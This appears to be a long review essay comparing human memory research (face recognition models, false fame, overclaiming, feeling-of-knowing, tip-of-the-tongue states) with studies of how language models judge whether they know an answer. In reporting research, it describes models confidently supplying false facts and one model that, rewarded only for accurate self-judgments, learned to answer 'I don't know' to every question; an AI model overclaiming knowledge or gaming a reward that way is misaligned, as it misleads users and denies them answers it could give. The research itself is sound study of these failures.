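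Diaries of recognition failures are good evidence that a type of failure happens, but weaker evidence that a type doesn't happen. They give little indication of how often recognition fails, because participants didn't record their successes. They also omit any error the participant never discovered. The counts therefore probably understate confident mistakes, since someone who greets the wrong man by name may never find out, whereas someone who can't place a face is likely to notice.

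Hay, Young and Ellis (1991), in *Routes through the Face Recognition System*, avoided this problem by testing people in the laboratory. They showed participants famous and unfamiliar faces and asked whether each face was familiar, what they knew about the person, and what the person's name was. The researchers knew who everyone was, so they could count errors even when participants didn't notice them. In the first experiment, of the many possible combinations of answers, participants gave only those predicted by a fixed sequence of steps. The second experiment also supported the sequence.

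### The sequence from face to name

Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young set out the best-known version of this sequence in 1986. After the visual system encodes a face, a "face recognition unit" responds if the face matches the stored appearance of a known person, which makes the face seem familiar. The recognition unit then gives access to a "person identity node", which holds facts about the person, such as their occupation or where one usually meets them. The name comes last, from a separate store.

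The process can stop after any of these steps. If it stops after the recognition unit, the person seems familiar but nothing else comes to mind, as in the 233 diary incidents. If it stops after the identity node, facts about the person come to mind but the name does not. Wells describes a patient, studied by Flude and colleagues in 1989, who was shown photographs of very familiar people and could give the occupations of 85% of them but the names of only 15%.

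Healthy people's response times follow the same order. They can say that a face is familiar sooner than they can give the person's occupation, and they retrieve an occupation faster than a name. The words themselves don't fully explain the difference, because, as Burton, Jenkins and Robertson note, it is harder to learn that a man's surname is Baker than that he works as a baker.

*An appreciation of Bruce and Young's (1986) serial stage model* (Hanley, 2011) reviewed 25 years of evidence and found no compelling reason to abandon the claim that people recall someone's name only after other facts about them. But names may not need a separate memory store. *I recognize your face but I can't remember your name* (Burton and Bruce, 1992) reproduced the difficulty of recalling names in a simulation without one. In that account, names are hard to retrieve because a name usually belongs to one person,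 while many people share an occupation.

The last step in the sequence has no obvious counterpart in a language model that receives the name in its prompt, so the step from familiarity to biography is the one worth comparing. Burton and Bruce's point about shared and unique information may also be relevant, because Claude was right about Karpathy's field, which thousands of researchers share, but not about the paper, which only a few share. This is only a similarity in outcome, and it comes from one example.

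### A person node that holds no facts

The 1986 sequence puts identification and biography in the same stage. Burton, Bruce and Johnston (1990), in *Understanding face recognition with an interactive activation model*, turned the sequence into a computer simulation and separated identification from biography. Their network contains pools of simple units, with one unit for each known face, name, person and fact. Linked units in different pools excite each other, and units in the same pool inhibit each other.

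A person node in this network holds no information. The network represents the fact that Stan Laurel was a comedian only as a link between his node and a "comedian" unit, which other comedians' nodes share. In *From pixels to people*, Burton, Bruce and Hancock describe familiarity as the activation of any person node above a threshold. The same rule applies whether the activation started from a face or a name.

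A stripped-down version shows how a name can be familiar without bringing back any facts. Suppose the network has only three units in a row: the name "Stan Laurel", Laurel's person node, and "comedian". At each step, the activation a of a unit that receives excitation changes by

Δa = (1 − a) × input − 0.1(a + 0.1)

The first term pushes the unit toward the maximum of 1, and the second pulls it back toward its resting level of −0.1. Reading the name gives the name unit an outside input of 0.4. Each unit with an activation above zero also sends a tenth of that activation to its neighbors, multiplied by the strength of the link. These are the settings from *From pixels to people*. The three units settle at the following levels when both links have a strength of 1, and when the link between the person node and "comedian" has a strength of only 0.2:

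| Unit | Links intact | Biography link weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Name "Stan Laurel" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Laurel's person node | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| "Comedian" | 0.25 | −0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.2 for both familiarity and facts, the intact network signals that the name is familiar and retrieves "comedian". After the link is weakened, the name is still familiar, but "comedian" falls far below the threshold.

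The activation of Laurel's person node also falls, from 0.46 to 0.39, because links run both ways and the "comedian" unit normally helps to keep that node active. Burton, Bruce and Hancock used a familiarity threshold of 0.45 in their full network. At that threshold, the weakened version of this small network would no longer signal that the name is familiar. The full network has many more units and would settle at different levels, but facts still contribute to familiarity there, so losing them can make a name feel less familiar.

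The same two-way links explain why people recognize Stan Laurel's face faster just after seeing Oliver Hardy's. Hardy's node activates facts that the two men share, and these partly activate Laurel's node. In the full simulation, a person node reached the threshold after an average of 38 processing cycles when a related person's face came first, and 65 when the first face was unrelated. Related names produced a similar speedup. Familiarity in the network therefore depends on the current context as well as past exposure.

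Past exposure also speeds up recognition. When the network recognizes a face, a learning rule strengthens the link from that face to the person node. The node took 79 cycles to reach the threshold without past exposure, 65 after a different picture of the same person, and 60 after the same picture. The network therefore has the kind of graded signal that the computational version of the comparison requires, and the signal can remain when the facts cannot be retrieved.

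The network explains why the passenger can't place the butcher, but not why anyone would give a false answer. When the "comedian" unit stays below its threshold, the network retrieves no fact, and it has no mechanism for turning a strong sense of familiarity into a guess.

### Patient ME

A weakened link to biographical information also fits the case of ME, a patient with amnesia. In 1991, de Haan, Young and Newcombe reported that she could tell famous names from unfamiliar ones but couldn't say who the people were. According to Wells, she also matched names to faces for 88% of the famous people she was shown, though she couldn't recall biographical information about them.

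The matching result is a problem for the 1986 sequence, in which the identity node both connects a face to a name and stores the biography. Damage to that store should have prevented ME from matching faces to names. In the 1990 network, the face and the name both lead to a node that holds no facts, so ME could match them through this node even if its links to biography had stopped working.

A generally weak memory might explain the first result, as it might in other amnesic patients, because judging whether a name is famous takes less memory than explaining who the person is. The matching result is harder to explain that way, because a vague sense that a face and a name are both familiar isn't enough to tell which name belongs to which face.

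Another patient, PH, had a different impairment and did no better than chance when sorting faces into known and unknown. PH recognized all of the same people from their names, so the knowledge of them was intact. Seeing a face also made PH faster at recognizing the name of a related person. Burton, Bruce and Hancock explain this by weakening the link between the face and the person node in their model. The node then receives too little activation to signal familiarity but still passes some on to facts and related people.

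Patients such as ME and PH can show that familiarity and access to facts are separable, but they are a less reliable guide to how the whole system is organized. In *Faces, people and the brain*, Young (2018) recalls that he and Bruce used limited patient evidence to argue that brain damage could impair recognition of identity and expressions independently. Their argument turned out to be partly a misreading of the evidence.

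Researchers also disagree about where familiarity arises. *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders in right and left variants* describes a model in which separate recognition units for faces and voices generate the feeling of familiarity, before any shared person node. If that model is right, familiar faces and familiar names may depend on different signals, and findings about faces would be less informative about names.

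Patients can lose knowledge of places as well as people. In *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage*, researchers tested patients with damage on one side of the brain and patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge. All of these groups had trouble matching landmarks to their names and faces to names or professions. Tests of language models cover places and creative works as well as people, so this result makes it more reasonable to compare them with the human findings.

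### Ordinary names that became famous

The diary participants who found a face familiar usually realized that they couldn't place it. In Larry Jacoby's false-fame experiments, familiarity led people to a wrong answer. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had students read a list of names aloud and later judge which names in a larger set were famous. The non-famous names included Sebastian Weisdorf and Valerie Marsh. The researchers chose famous names, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, that most students would recognize without being able to say what the person had done.

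In the second experiment, every name on the first list was non-famous, and the researchers told the students so before the fame test. Anyone who recollected reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" on the list could be certain that he wasn't famous. But if the name seemed familiar and the student didn't remember why, fame was a tempting explanation. Half of the 40 students read the list with full attention. The others listened to a stream of digits at the same time and had to detect runs of three odd numbers. A third experiment moved the digit task to the fame test itself. The students called the non-famous names famous at these rates:

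| Condition | New names | Names read earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, full attention | 31% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, divided attention while reading | 17% | 27% |
| Experiment 3, full attention | 18% | 13% |
| Experiment 3, divided attention during the fame test | 14% | 28% |

Students with full attention were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it earlier, because they could often remember seeing it on the list. When their attention was divided, having read the name made them more likely to call it famous, and twice as likely in the third experiment.

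Divided attention reduced students' ability to recollect the list and reject its names, but it didn't seem to change how familiar the names became. On a separate memory test in the second experiment, students recognized 63% of the names they had read with full attention and 30% of those they had read with divided attention. Jacoby and colleagues used these rates to estimate how often students called a name famous when they didn't recognize it from the list. For names read with full attention, the estimate is 0.19/(1 − 0.63) = 51%, compared with 31% for new names. For names read with divided attention, it is 0.27/(1 − 0.30) = 39%, compared with 19% for new names. Reading a name therefore raised the rate by 20 percentage points in both groups.

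The calculation is the exclusion equation from Jacoby's later process dissociation procedure, so it depends on similar assumptions. Students in the divided-attention group were also more cautious in general, calling only 49% of the truly famous names famous, compared with 62% in the full-attention group. The meaningful comparison is therefore between new and old names within each group. In a comparison across groups, the divided-attention group's 27% for old names would look unremarkable next to the full-attention group's 31% for new names.

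A delay can have the same effect as divided attention. In separate experiments from 1989, Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko lengthened the time between reading the names and judging them. According to Macmillan's *Memory for Names*, after 24 hours participants were biased toward calling the names they had read earlier famous, whether or not those names were famous. Telling people to keep track of where they had encountered information could overcome the effect.

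Mahzarin Banaji later adapted the procedure with delays of 24 or 48 hours and found that participants needed less evidence to call a familiar man's name famous than a familiar woman's. A feeling of familiarity doesn't reveal its cause, and people seem to draw on their expectations to explain it.

Jacoby and colleagues' experiments made it easy to rely on familiarity. The researchers told students that the famous names weren't as famous as Wayne Gretzky's and that nobody would ask what the people had done. In the third experiment, they excluded 11 students, more than a third of the divided-attention group, for missing too many digit runs. The excluded students behaved more like the full-attention group. Jacoby did the task himself and couldn't stop trying to recognize the names. The effect is therefore clearest in people who can stop checking their memory while they do something else.

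Unlike diary studies and studies of patients, these experiments can show that familiarity itself causes a false judgment, because the researchers decided which names each student read, and each name was old for some students and new for others. But the students only judged whether a name was famous and didn't have to say what Sebastian Weisdorf was famous for, so the results don't show that familiarity makes people invent facts.

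### Claiming to know things that don't exist

People also claim to know things they could never have encountered, which psychologists call overclaiming. In 2003, Paulhus and colleagues developed a way to measure it by mixing invented items with real ones and asking people how familiar they were with each. People who claim to know only the real items have genuine knowledge, and claiming to know the invented ones too shows a bias toward saying yes. Researchers make the same distinction between hits and false alarms in recognition tests.

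Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they really knew. This overclaiming was specific to the field. For example, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology in particular. Warning participants that some items were invented didn't remove the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming.

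These correlations don't show that feeling like an expert causes overclaiming, since some people may rate themselves highly on everything. The researchers therefore changed how much people felt like experts by giving them either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. The easy quiz led people to claim familiarity with more places that don't exist, according to the study's abstract as reported in *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015).

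Overclaiming has a different origin from false fame. The students in Jacoby's experiments had read the name "Sebastian Weisdorf" and misunderstood why it seemed familiar. The places in Atir's experiments were invented, so participants' claims to know them couldn't come from memories of them. Participants may have reasoned that someone who knows geography would probably know these places too. A language model's claim to recognize an invented person could be either kind of error, because an invented name can resemble real names in the training data or belong to a topic that the data covers well.

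Participants in the overclaiming studies rated their knowledge but didn't have to prove it. Someone who claims to know an invented town might admit to knowing nothing about it if asked for its population. A language model that gives a birthplace for a made-up person goes beyond claiming familiarity and supplies a false detail. The best-known examples of people sincerely supplying false details are patients who confabulate after brain damage.

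## Judging that an answer is known before it is found

Overclaiming studies test people on things that don't exist, but psychologists have also studied the more ordinary case in which an answer exists and a person can't think of it. A feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that they could recognize or later retrieve an answer they can't produce now. When the feeling is very strong, people say the answer is on the tip of the tongue. The basis of this judgment is the main issue for the comparison with language models. If the judgment depends on how familiar the question sounds, it should fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing from memory.

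### Recall, judge, recognize

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard test. Participants first try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognize it. They then take a multiple-choice test, which can reveal knowledge they couldn't recall. In an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the choices for a question about the solar system were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

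Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the judgments relatively accurate. Later studies agree that they are better than chance but far from perfect. In a result from Koriat's *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), when a participant recognized only one of two items and had given one a high judgment and the other a low one, the recognized item had the high judgment about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Koriat included items that participants had recalled in full, so the figure for failed recall alone is probably lower.

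Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat compares this to checking a computer's directory for a file name without opening the file, and Gershman and colleagues' key-value theory is a more recent, related idea. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. Nelson and colleagues found that people do search longer when they feel that they know the answer, at least for questions they end up leaving blank.

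If Hart was right, the judgment should depend on whether the answer is stored. Two rival accounts hold that people cannot directly detect whether it is stored and instead infer from other cues that they know it.

### Familiar questions seem answerable

Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question is, which is called cue familiarity. In her experiments, participants first judged how common certain words were and later saw some of those words in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words earlier made them more likely to expect to know the answers, but no more likely to recall or recognize them.

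Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, asked participants to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to calculate it. In an example given by Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, exposure to 25 + 39 made people more inclined to claim that they knew 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, although they had never seen those problems. They had no stored answer to detect, so the familiar numbers must have caused the feeling. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not simply an early retrieval of the answer.

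*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) varied the cue and the answer separately. Participants first rated half of the cue words for pleasantness, which made those cues more familiar. They then learned pairs of words, each made up of a cue and an answer. They either read the answer or generated it themselves, and generating a word makes it easier to recall. Generating the answers increased recall but didn't change the feeling of knowing, whereas rating the cues increased the feeling of knowing but didn't change recall. These results are the reverse of what Hart's monitor predicts.

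The separation was less clear in a third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, because exposure to the answers also raised the judgments. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in a 1993 study by Metcalfe and colleagues, making the cues familiar also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. Familiar cues may therefore raise the judgments partly by bringing more information to mind.

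Unfamiliarity itself affects whether people think they know an answer. When experimenters made unanswerable questions more familiar, participants took longer to respond "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress a default "can't answer" reply. The two cases are alike only in their outcomes, but they are a closer match than the butcher on the bus example, because here familiarity interferes with admitting ignorance.

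### Wrong fragments count too

In his accessibility account, Asher Koriat of the University of Haifa argued that the feeling of knowing comes from the search itself. A failed attempt to retrieve an answer still turns up fragments, such as a first letter or a related name, and people judge whether they know the answer by how much turns up and how easily. If they can't tell which fragments are correct, wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

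Koriat tested this with nonsense strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, which were almost entirely unfamiliar. Thirty students each saw 40 strings, one at a time. After seeing a string for one second, they named the ink colors of words for about 18 seconds. They then reported as many of its letters as they could, estimated their chance of recognizing it, and tried to pick it from eight options. They lost all the points for a string if they reported a single wrong letter, which gave them good reason not to guess.

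| Letters reported | Average estimate of recognizing the string | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

These totals combine right and wrong letters. When Koriat held the number of correct letters constant, the judgment still rose with the number of wrong ones in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition usually fell. On two occasions, a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the two estimates averaged 90%. Both students had remembered the string from the previous trial instead.

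The participants' judgments predicted recognition well overall because 89% of the letters they reported were correct. The number of letters reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well as the judgments did. The accuracy of the judgments therefore reflects the fact that memory mostly returns correct information, rather than any special insight into memory.

The feeling of knowing should mislead people when memory mostly returns wrong information, and Koriat (1995) found that it does. The study sorted general-knowledge questions by how often the answers people gave were correct. A stronger feeling of knowing predicted better recognition for questions that usually drew correct answers, but for questions that usually drew wrong answers it either didn't predict recognition or predicted worse recognition.

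One of the misleading questions asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody got it right, and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming at least nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the correct one at 45%, but only 8% did. Another group, asked the same question about the College of William and Mary, offered no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know. Both questions have the same 50 possible answers, so the difference must come from the name.

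### Familiarity first, content afterwards

Koriat and Levy-Sadot used the Yale example to combine the two accounts. In their model, the familiarity of the name determines whether people search their memory thoroughly. If they do, what they find can further strengthen their feeling that they know the answer. If the name is unfamiliar, they barely search, so the number of candidate answers they could have thought of has little effect on that feeling.

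They wrote sets of four questions to test this. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, and then asked the same about *The Legend of Joseph*, a much less familiar ballet. People can name more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions should bring more candidates to mind. Forty students tried to answer such questions and estimated their chance of picking the correct answer from four options:

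| | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Familiar name (*Swan Lake*) | 49% |
| Unfamiliar name (*The Legend of Joseph*) | 33% |
| Many candidates (composers) | 45% |
| Few candidates (choreographers) | 38% |

The number of candidates mattered mainly when the name was familiar, as the model predicts. The students recognized only 28% of the answers, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The same pattern held for eight sets of questions that nobody answered correctly, which is further evidence against Hart's monitor.

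Unlike participants in the false-fame studies, the students in this experiment could write down a specific answer. They did so more often when the name was familiar, and three-quarters of all their answers were wrong. When they wrote an answer, they estimated their chance of recognizing the correct one at 77% on average, compared with 37% when they left a blank. However, they also gave more correct answers for familiar names, and the researchers chose names that were already familiar instead of making unfamiliar names familiar. The result therefore suggests that familiarity contributes to wrong answers, but doesn't isolate it as the cause.

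The proposed order of events has weaker support than the claim that both cues matter. In a second experiment, 60 students bet on which questions they would later answer correctly when given two options. Half bet immediately and half after ten seconds. If that order is right, the immediate bets should have depended almost entirely on familiarity. Familiarity did have a large effect, with students betting on 60% of familiar questions and 22% of unfamiliar ones. But the number of candidate answers also had an effect, with students betting on 48% of questions with many candidates and 35% of those with few. The immediate bets took about two seconds, including reading time, so some students may already have started to search. Candidates may also come to mind automatically, before any deliberate search.

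### A yes-or-no judgment in language models

Researchers have borrowed the term "feeling of knowing" for language models, sometimes loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review work on how models monitor themselves. They find that researchers disagree on a definition and on whether models do it at all.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, do give an exact definition, and they don't claim that models feel anything. They ask a model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

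J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If P(yes) is 0.6 and P(no) is 0.2, J is 0.75, which counts as a "yes" because it is above 0.5. The researchers then check whether the model's actual answer is right. An illusion is a "yes" for a question the model gets wrong, and an omission is a "no" for a question it gets right.

Fu and colleagues' method is closer to Reder's quick judgments than to Hart's test. Hart asked participants about questions they had already failed to answer, then checked whether they recognized the answer. Fu and colleagues ask about all questions, including easy ones, and check whether the model produces the answer.

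To locate the judgment inside Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Fu and colleagues scrambled the activations for the name in a question, restored them one layer at a time, and checked when the original yes-or-no judgment returned. Recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the 7B version, it peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 under six wordings of the prompt. Earlier work on other models had placed factual associations about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take this difference in depth as a sign that the judgment is separate from recalling the fact.

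The gap is weak evidence for that, because the two figures come from different models and different experiments. Also, any answer has to take shape late in a model, at the last tokens of the prompt. The tracing shows this pattern too, with the effect at the question's tokens concentrated in early and middle layers and the late effect at the tokens after the question. A late peak is therefore expected even if the judgment depends heavily on retrieved facts.

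Better evidence for a separation comes from changing what a model knows. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on factual questions and answers, which means that they continued the models' training on those examples. All seven became more accurate, but in six the judgment became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgment | Illusions (share of wrong answers) | Omissions (share of right answers) |
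|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 → 0.50 | 28% → 1% | 85% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 → 0.49 | 56% → 62% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 → 0.52 | 8% → 18% | 68% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 → 0.68 | 51% → 36% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 → 0.77 | 50% → 59% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.79 | 62% → 73% | 8% → 8% |
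| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 → 0.63 | 81% → 70% | 16% → 25% |

Qwen2.5-3B gained 12 points of accuracy, while its ability to judge whether it knew an answer fell almost to chance. Most of the other declines were small, and the two smallest models had little of that ability to begin with. The 7B model became too cautious, while the 32B model became more prone to illusions.

The 32B model also shows why a good AUROC doesn't prevent confident errors. Before fine-tuning, it had the best AUROC of the seven, so it usually gave higher scores to questions it could answer than to those it couldn't. But out of 100 questions, it got 32 wrong and judged that it could answer about 20 of those, because too many of its scores were above 0.5.

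Training the models on the judgment after training them on the facts raised AUROC above its original level in all seven, but also increased illusions in five. Fu and colleagues then developed a method that trains the judgment on successive snapshots of a model as it learns new facts. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.81 on questions outside its training set, though it still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong.

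### Training models to report what they know

A model that answers most questions correctly can seem to know itself well by always replying "yes". Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, avoid this with a version of d′, the measure of separation from recognition tests:

d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

Here z is the inverse of Φ. A model was asked each trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knew the answer, so it couldn't base that judgment on an answer it had already written.

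Gemini 3 Flash's judgments of whether it knew the answer matched its results on 91% of questions. Replying "yes" every time would have matched on 93%, the share it answered correctly. Its d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published rates imply that Gemini replied "yes" for about 88% of the questions it got wrong, GPT-5.2 for about 77%, and Claude for about 53%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

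To improve the judgments of smaller open models, Park and colleagues made many copies of each model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the model toward the changes that scored well. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for a judgment that matched the result. Qwen2.5-3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and Gemma 3 4B's from 0.04 to 0.92. Both points were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only matching judgments, a model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, so that its judgments that it didn't know the answer were correct.

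The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which let the model either answer a question or reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5-3B made the appropriate choice 78% of the time, up from 60%. Training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily improve its judgment of what it knows. R-Tuning, a method that teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, did very well on its own measure of refusal, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

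### Judging without acting

The feeling of knowing affects how long people search for an answer. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, looked for a similar link in nine language models. They asked each model to rate its chance of solving a problem before it started and its confidence after it finished. Higher ratings went with more correct solutions, but the length of the models' reasoning didn't vary consistently with their ratings.

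The researchers then built a program in which a small classifier, fitted separately to each model, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept a solution or make the model try again. On a retry, the program shows the model its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning. With this program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.9% of 1,859 problems, up from 48.3%.

Some of that gain comes from trying more than once. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them reached 53.7%, so a fairer estimate is that the ratings add about three points. Using the ratings also took fewer attempts, 2.4 on average. These were science, coding and visual problems, not questions about people, and reasoning for longer isn't the same as declining to answer. Still, the result leaves two possible causes of a confident false answer. The model's judgment may be wrong, as in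 Fu and colleagues' illusions, or it may be right but have too little influence on what the model does next.

### Familiarity on its own

Unlike Schwartz and Metcalfe's work, none of these three studies made a cue more familiar while leaving knowledge of the answer unchanged.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out cue familiarity. They taught a small model facts about invented events, then trained it to judge whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practiced judging them. They argue that familiarity from earlier training can't explain this, since the events don't exist. But they had taught the model half of the question-and-answer pairs, and its accuracy was then about 50%. If the questions it could answer were mostly those it had seen, saying "yes" to every familiar question would also have produced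 a high d′.

Fu and colleagues came closer by placing short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, after removing any text that contained the answer:

| Text before the question | Average judgment (J) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

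The judgment was 0.49 higher with related words than with unrelated words, mostly because the unrelated words lowered it. Related words raised it by only 0.07 compared with no text, and accuracy rose too. The incorrect sentences are more informative because they raised the judgment the most while accuracy fell slightly. This result resembles Koriat's wrong letters more than Reder's familiar numbers, since the sentences supply content rather than only repeating the name.

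Another of their results fits the accessibility account. On the 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, its average judgment was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same one. However, Fu and colleagues ran both tests only on a model they had trained to make these judgments, not on the original model, so the training may have produced the effect.

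An experiment closer to the human ones would train a model on passages that mention some invented people many times and others only once, and never give their birthplaces. The experimenter would then ask the model whether it knows where each person was born, and ask for the birthplace. To rule out peculiarities of particular names, the experimenter would make each name frequent for one copy of the model and rare for another, as Jacoby did with Sebastian Weisdorf. If the model said "yes" and made up birthplaces more often for the names it had seen more, familiarity alone would be the cause.

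## Answers that are stored but not produced: tip-of-the-tongue states and recall failures in models

When a language model predicts that it can answer a question but gets it wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. People experience the second kind of failure in tip-of-the-tongue states, when they are sure they know a word but can't say it. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that these states occur about once a week, often for proper names, and that people find the word during the experience about half the time.

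A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state knows the meaning but can't produce the name. *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue* cites a study in which people in this state could give someone's occupation or hobbies but could hardly produce the name. A model that recognizes "Andrej Karpathy" but lacks a fact about him has the reverse problem. The closer counterpart is a question that gives a model a description and asks for a name, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis). Nearly all models do worse on questions like this than on questions like where Oasis played their first gig.

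### Parts of a missing word

Roger Brown and David McNeill ran the first systematic experiment on tip-of-the-tongue states, which they reported in 1966 in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*. They read the definitions of 49 uncommon words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students. Whenever students felt sure that they knew a word and were about to recall it, they guessed its first letter and number of syllables and wrote down other words that came to mind. For "sampan", these included similar-sounding words such as "Saipan" and "sarong", and words with similar meanings such as "houseboat" and "junk".

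The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of them, they recognized the word when they heard it or found the word they had been looking for, so the researchers could check their guesses:

| | Right first letter | Right number of syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Students' guesses | 57% | 57% |
| Words of similar sound | 49% | 48% |
| Words of similar meaning | 8% | 20% |

The words of similar meaning provide a baseline, since most of their matches in sound should be accidental. Compared with that baseline, the students knew a lot about the first letter. Their syllable guesses are weaker evidence than they look, because 99 of the 233 words had three syllables, so someone who always guessed "three" would have been right 42% of the time.

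In the other 127 cases, the word the researchers read out was not the one the student had in mind, and the student never found the intended word. Being sure of knowing a word therefore doesn't guarantee that it is the right word, or that it is in memory at all. According to Oliver, Li and colleagues in *Neither Cue Familiarity nor Semantic Cues Increase the Likelihood of Repeating*, researchers who study language production regard the tip-of-the-tongue state as a failure to get from a word to its sounds, while those who study how people monitor their own memory regard it as a subjective experience. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, take the second view and call the state a feeling about retrieval. Researchers who study recall failures in models deal only with the first view, because they test whether the answer is stored and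 make no claim about feelings.

### Weak links to a word's sounds

The most influential explanation, according to the recent review *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, is still the transmission-deficit account that Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991. It describes memory for words as a network of linked units, much like Burton's network of faces, people and facts. Excitation spreads from the parts of a word's meaning to the word itself, and then to its syllables and sounds. Many links connect the parts of a meaning, so one weak link does little harm, but a sound usually depends on a single link. If that link is weak, the speaker has the meaning but can't say the word. Links weaken with age and disuse, which explains why tip-of-the-tongue states are more common in older people and with rare words.

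A rival explanation is that a similar word comes to mind first and blocks the right one. Saying a word that shares sounds with the missing one should help recall if the problem is a weak link, but hurt it if similar words get in the way.

James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, tested these predictions. In their second experiment, 18 younger and 18 older adults tried to answer 80 general-knowledge questions. After each tip-of-the-tongue or "don't know" response, they read ten words aloud and then saw the question again. In half of the lists, five of the words shared a few sounds with the answer. The related words for "abdicate", for example, included "indigent" and "truncate". By the end of the session, the participants had found these shares of the answers:

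| First response | After unrelated words | After related words |
|---|---|---|
| Tip of the tongue, younger adults | 48% | 70% |
| Tip of the tongue, older adults | 58% | 74% |
| "Don't know", younger adults | 2% | 3% |
| "Don't know", older adults | 8% | 7% |

Related words helped only people who were in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Each person had only a few such states, but 21 of the 28 people whose results differed between the two kinds of list did better after related words. This is evidence for the weak-link account and against blocking.

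The participants didn't seem to use the words as clues. James and Burke had told them that reading the words was a separate task, and nobody reported noticing how the lists worked. In an earlier study by Lynn Kozlowski, participants knew that a cue word sometimes rhymed with the answer. The rhymes helped just as much when people didn't know the answer as when it was on the tip of the tongue, probably because they could guess from the rhyme. A hidden cue is therefore a better test of whether a word is stored, because people are less likely to guess from it.

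The table leaves out many tip-of-the-tongue states that failed a later check, in which the participant gave a wrong answer or didn't pick the right one from a list. These made up 47% of the younger adults' tip-of-the-tongue responses and 41% of the older adults'. Some of these participants may have been thinking of another real word, but a tip-of-the-tongue response was still only slightly more likely than not to mean that the person knew the answer.

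### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew a similar distinction for 13 language models, between facts that a model has never stored and facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each fact. Every fact links two things, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk. A direct question asks for the one mentioned second in the article, and a reverse question asks for the one mentioned first.

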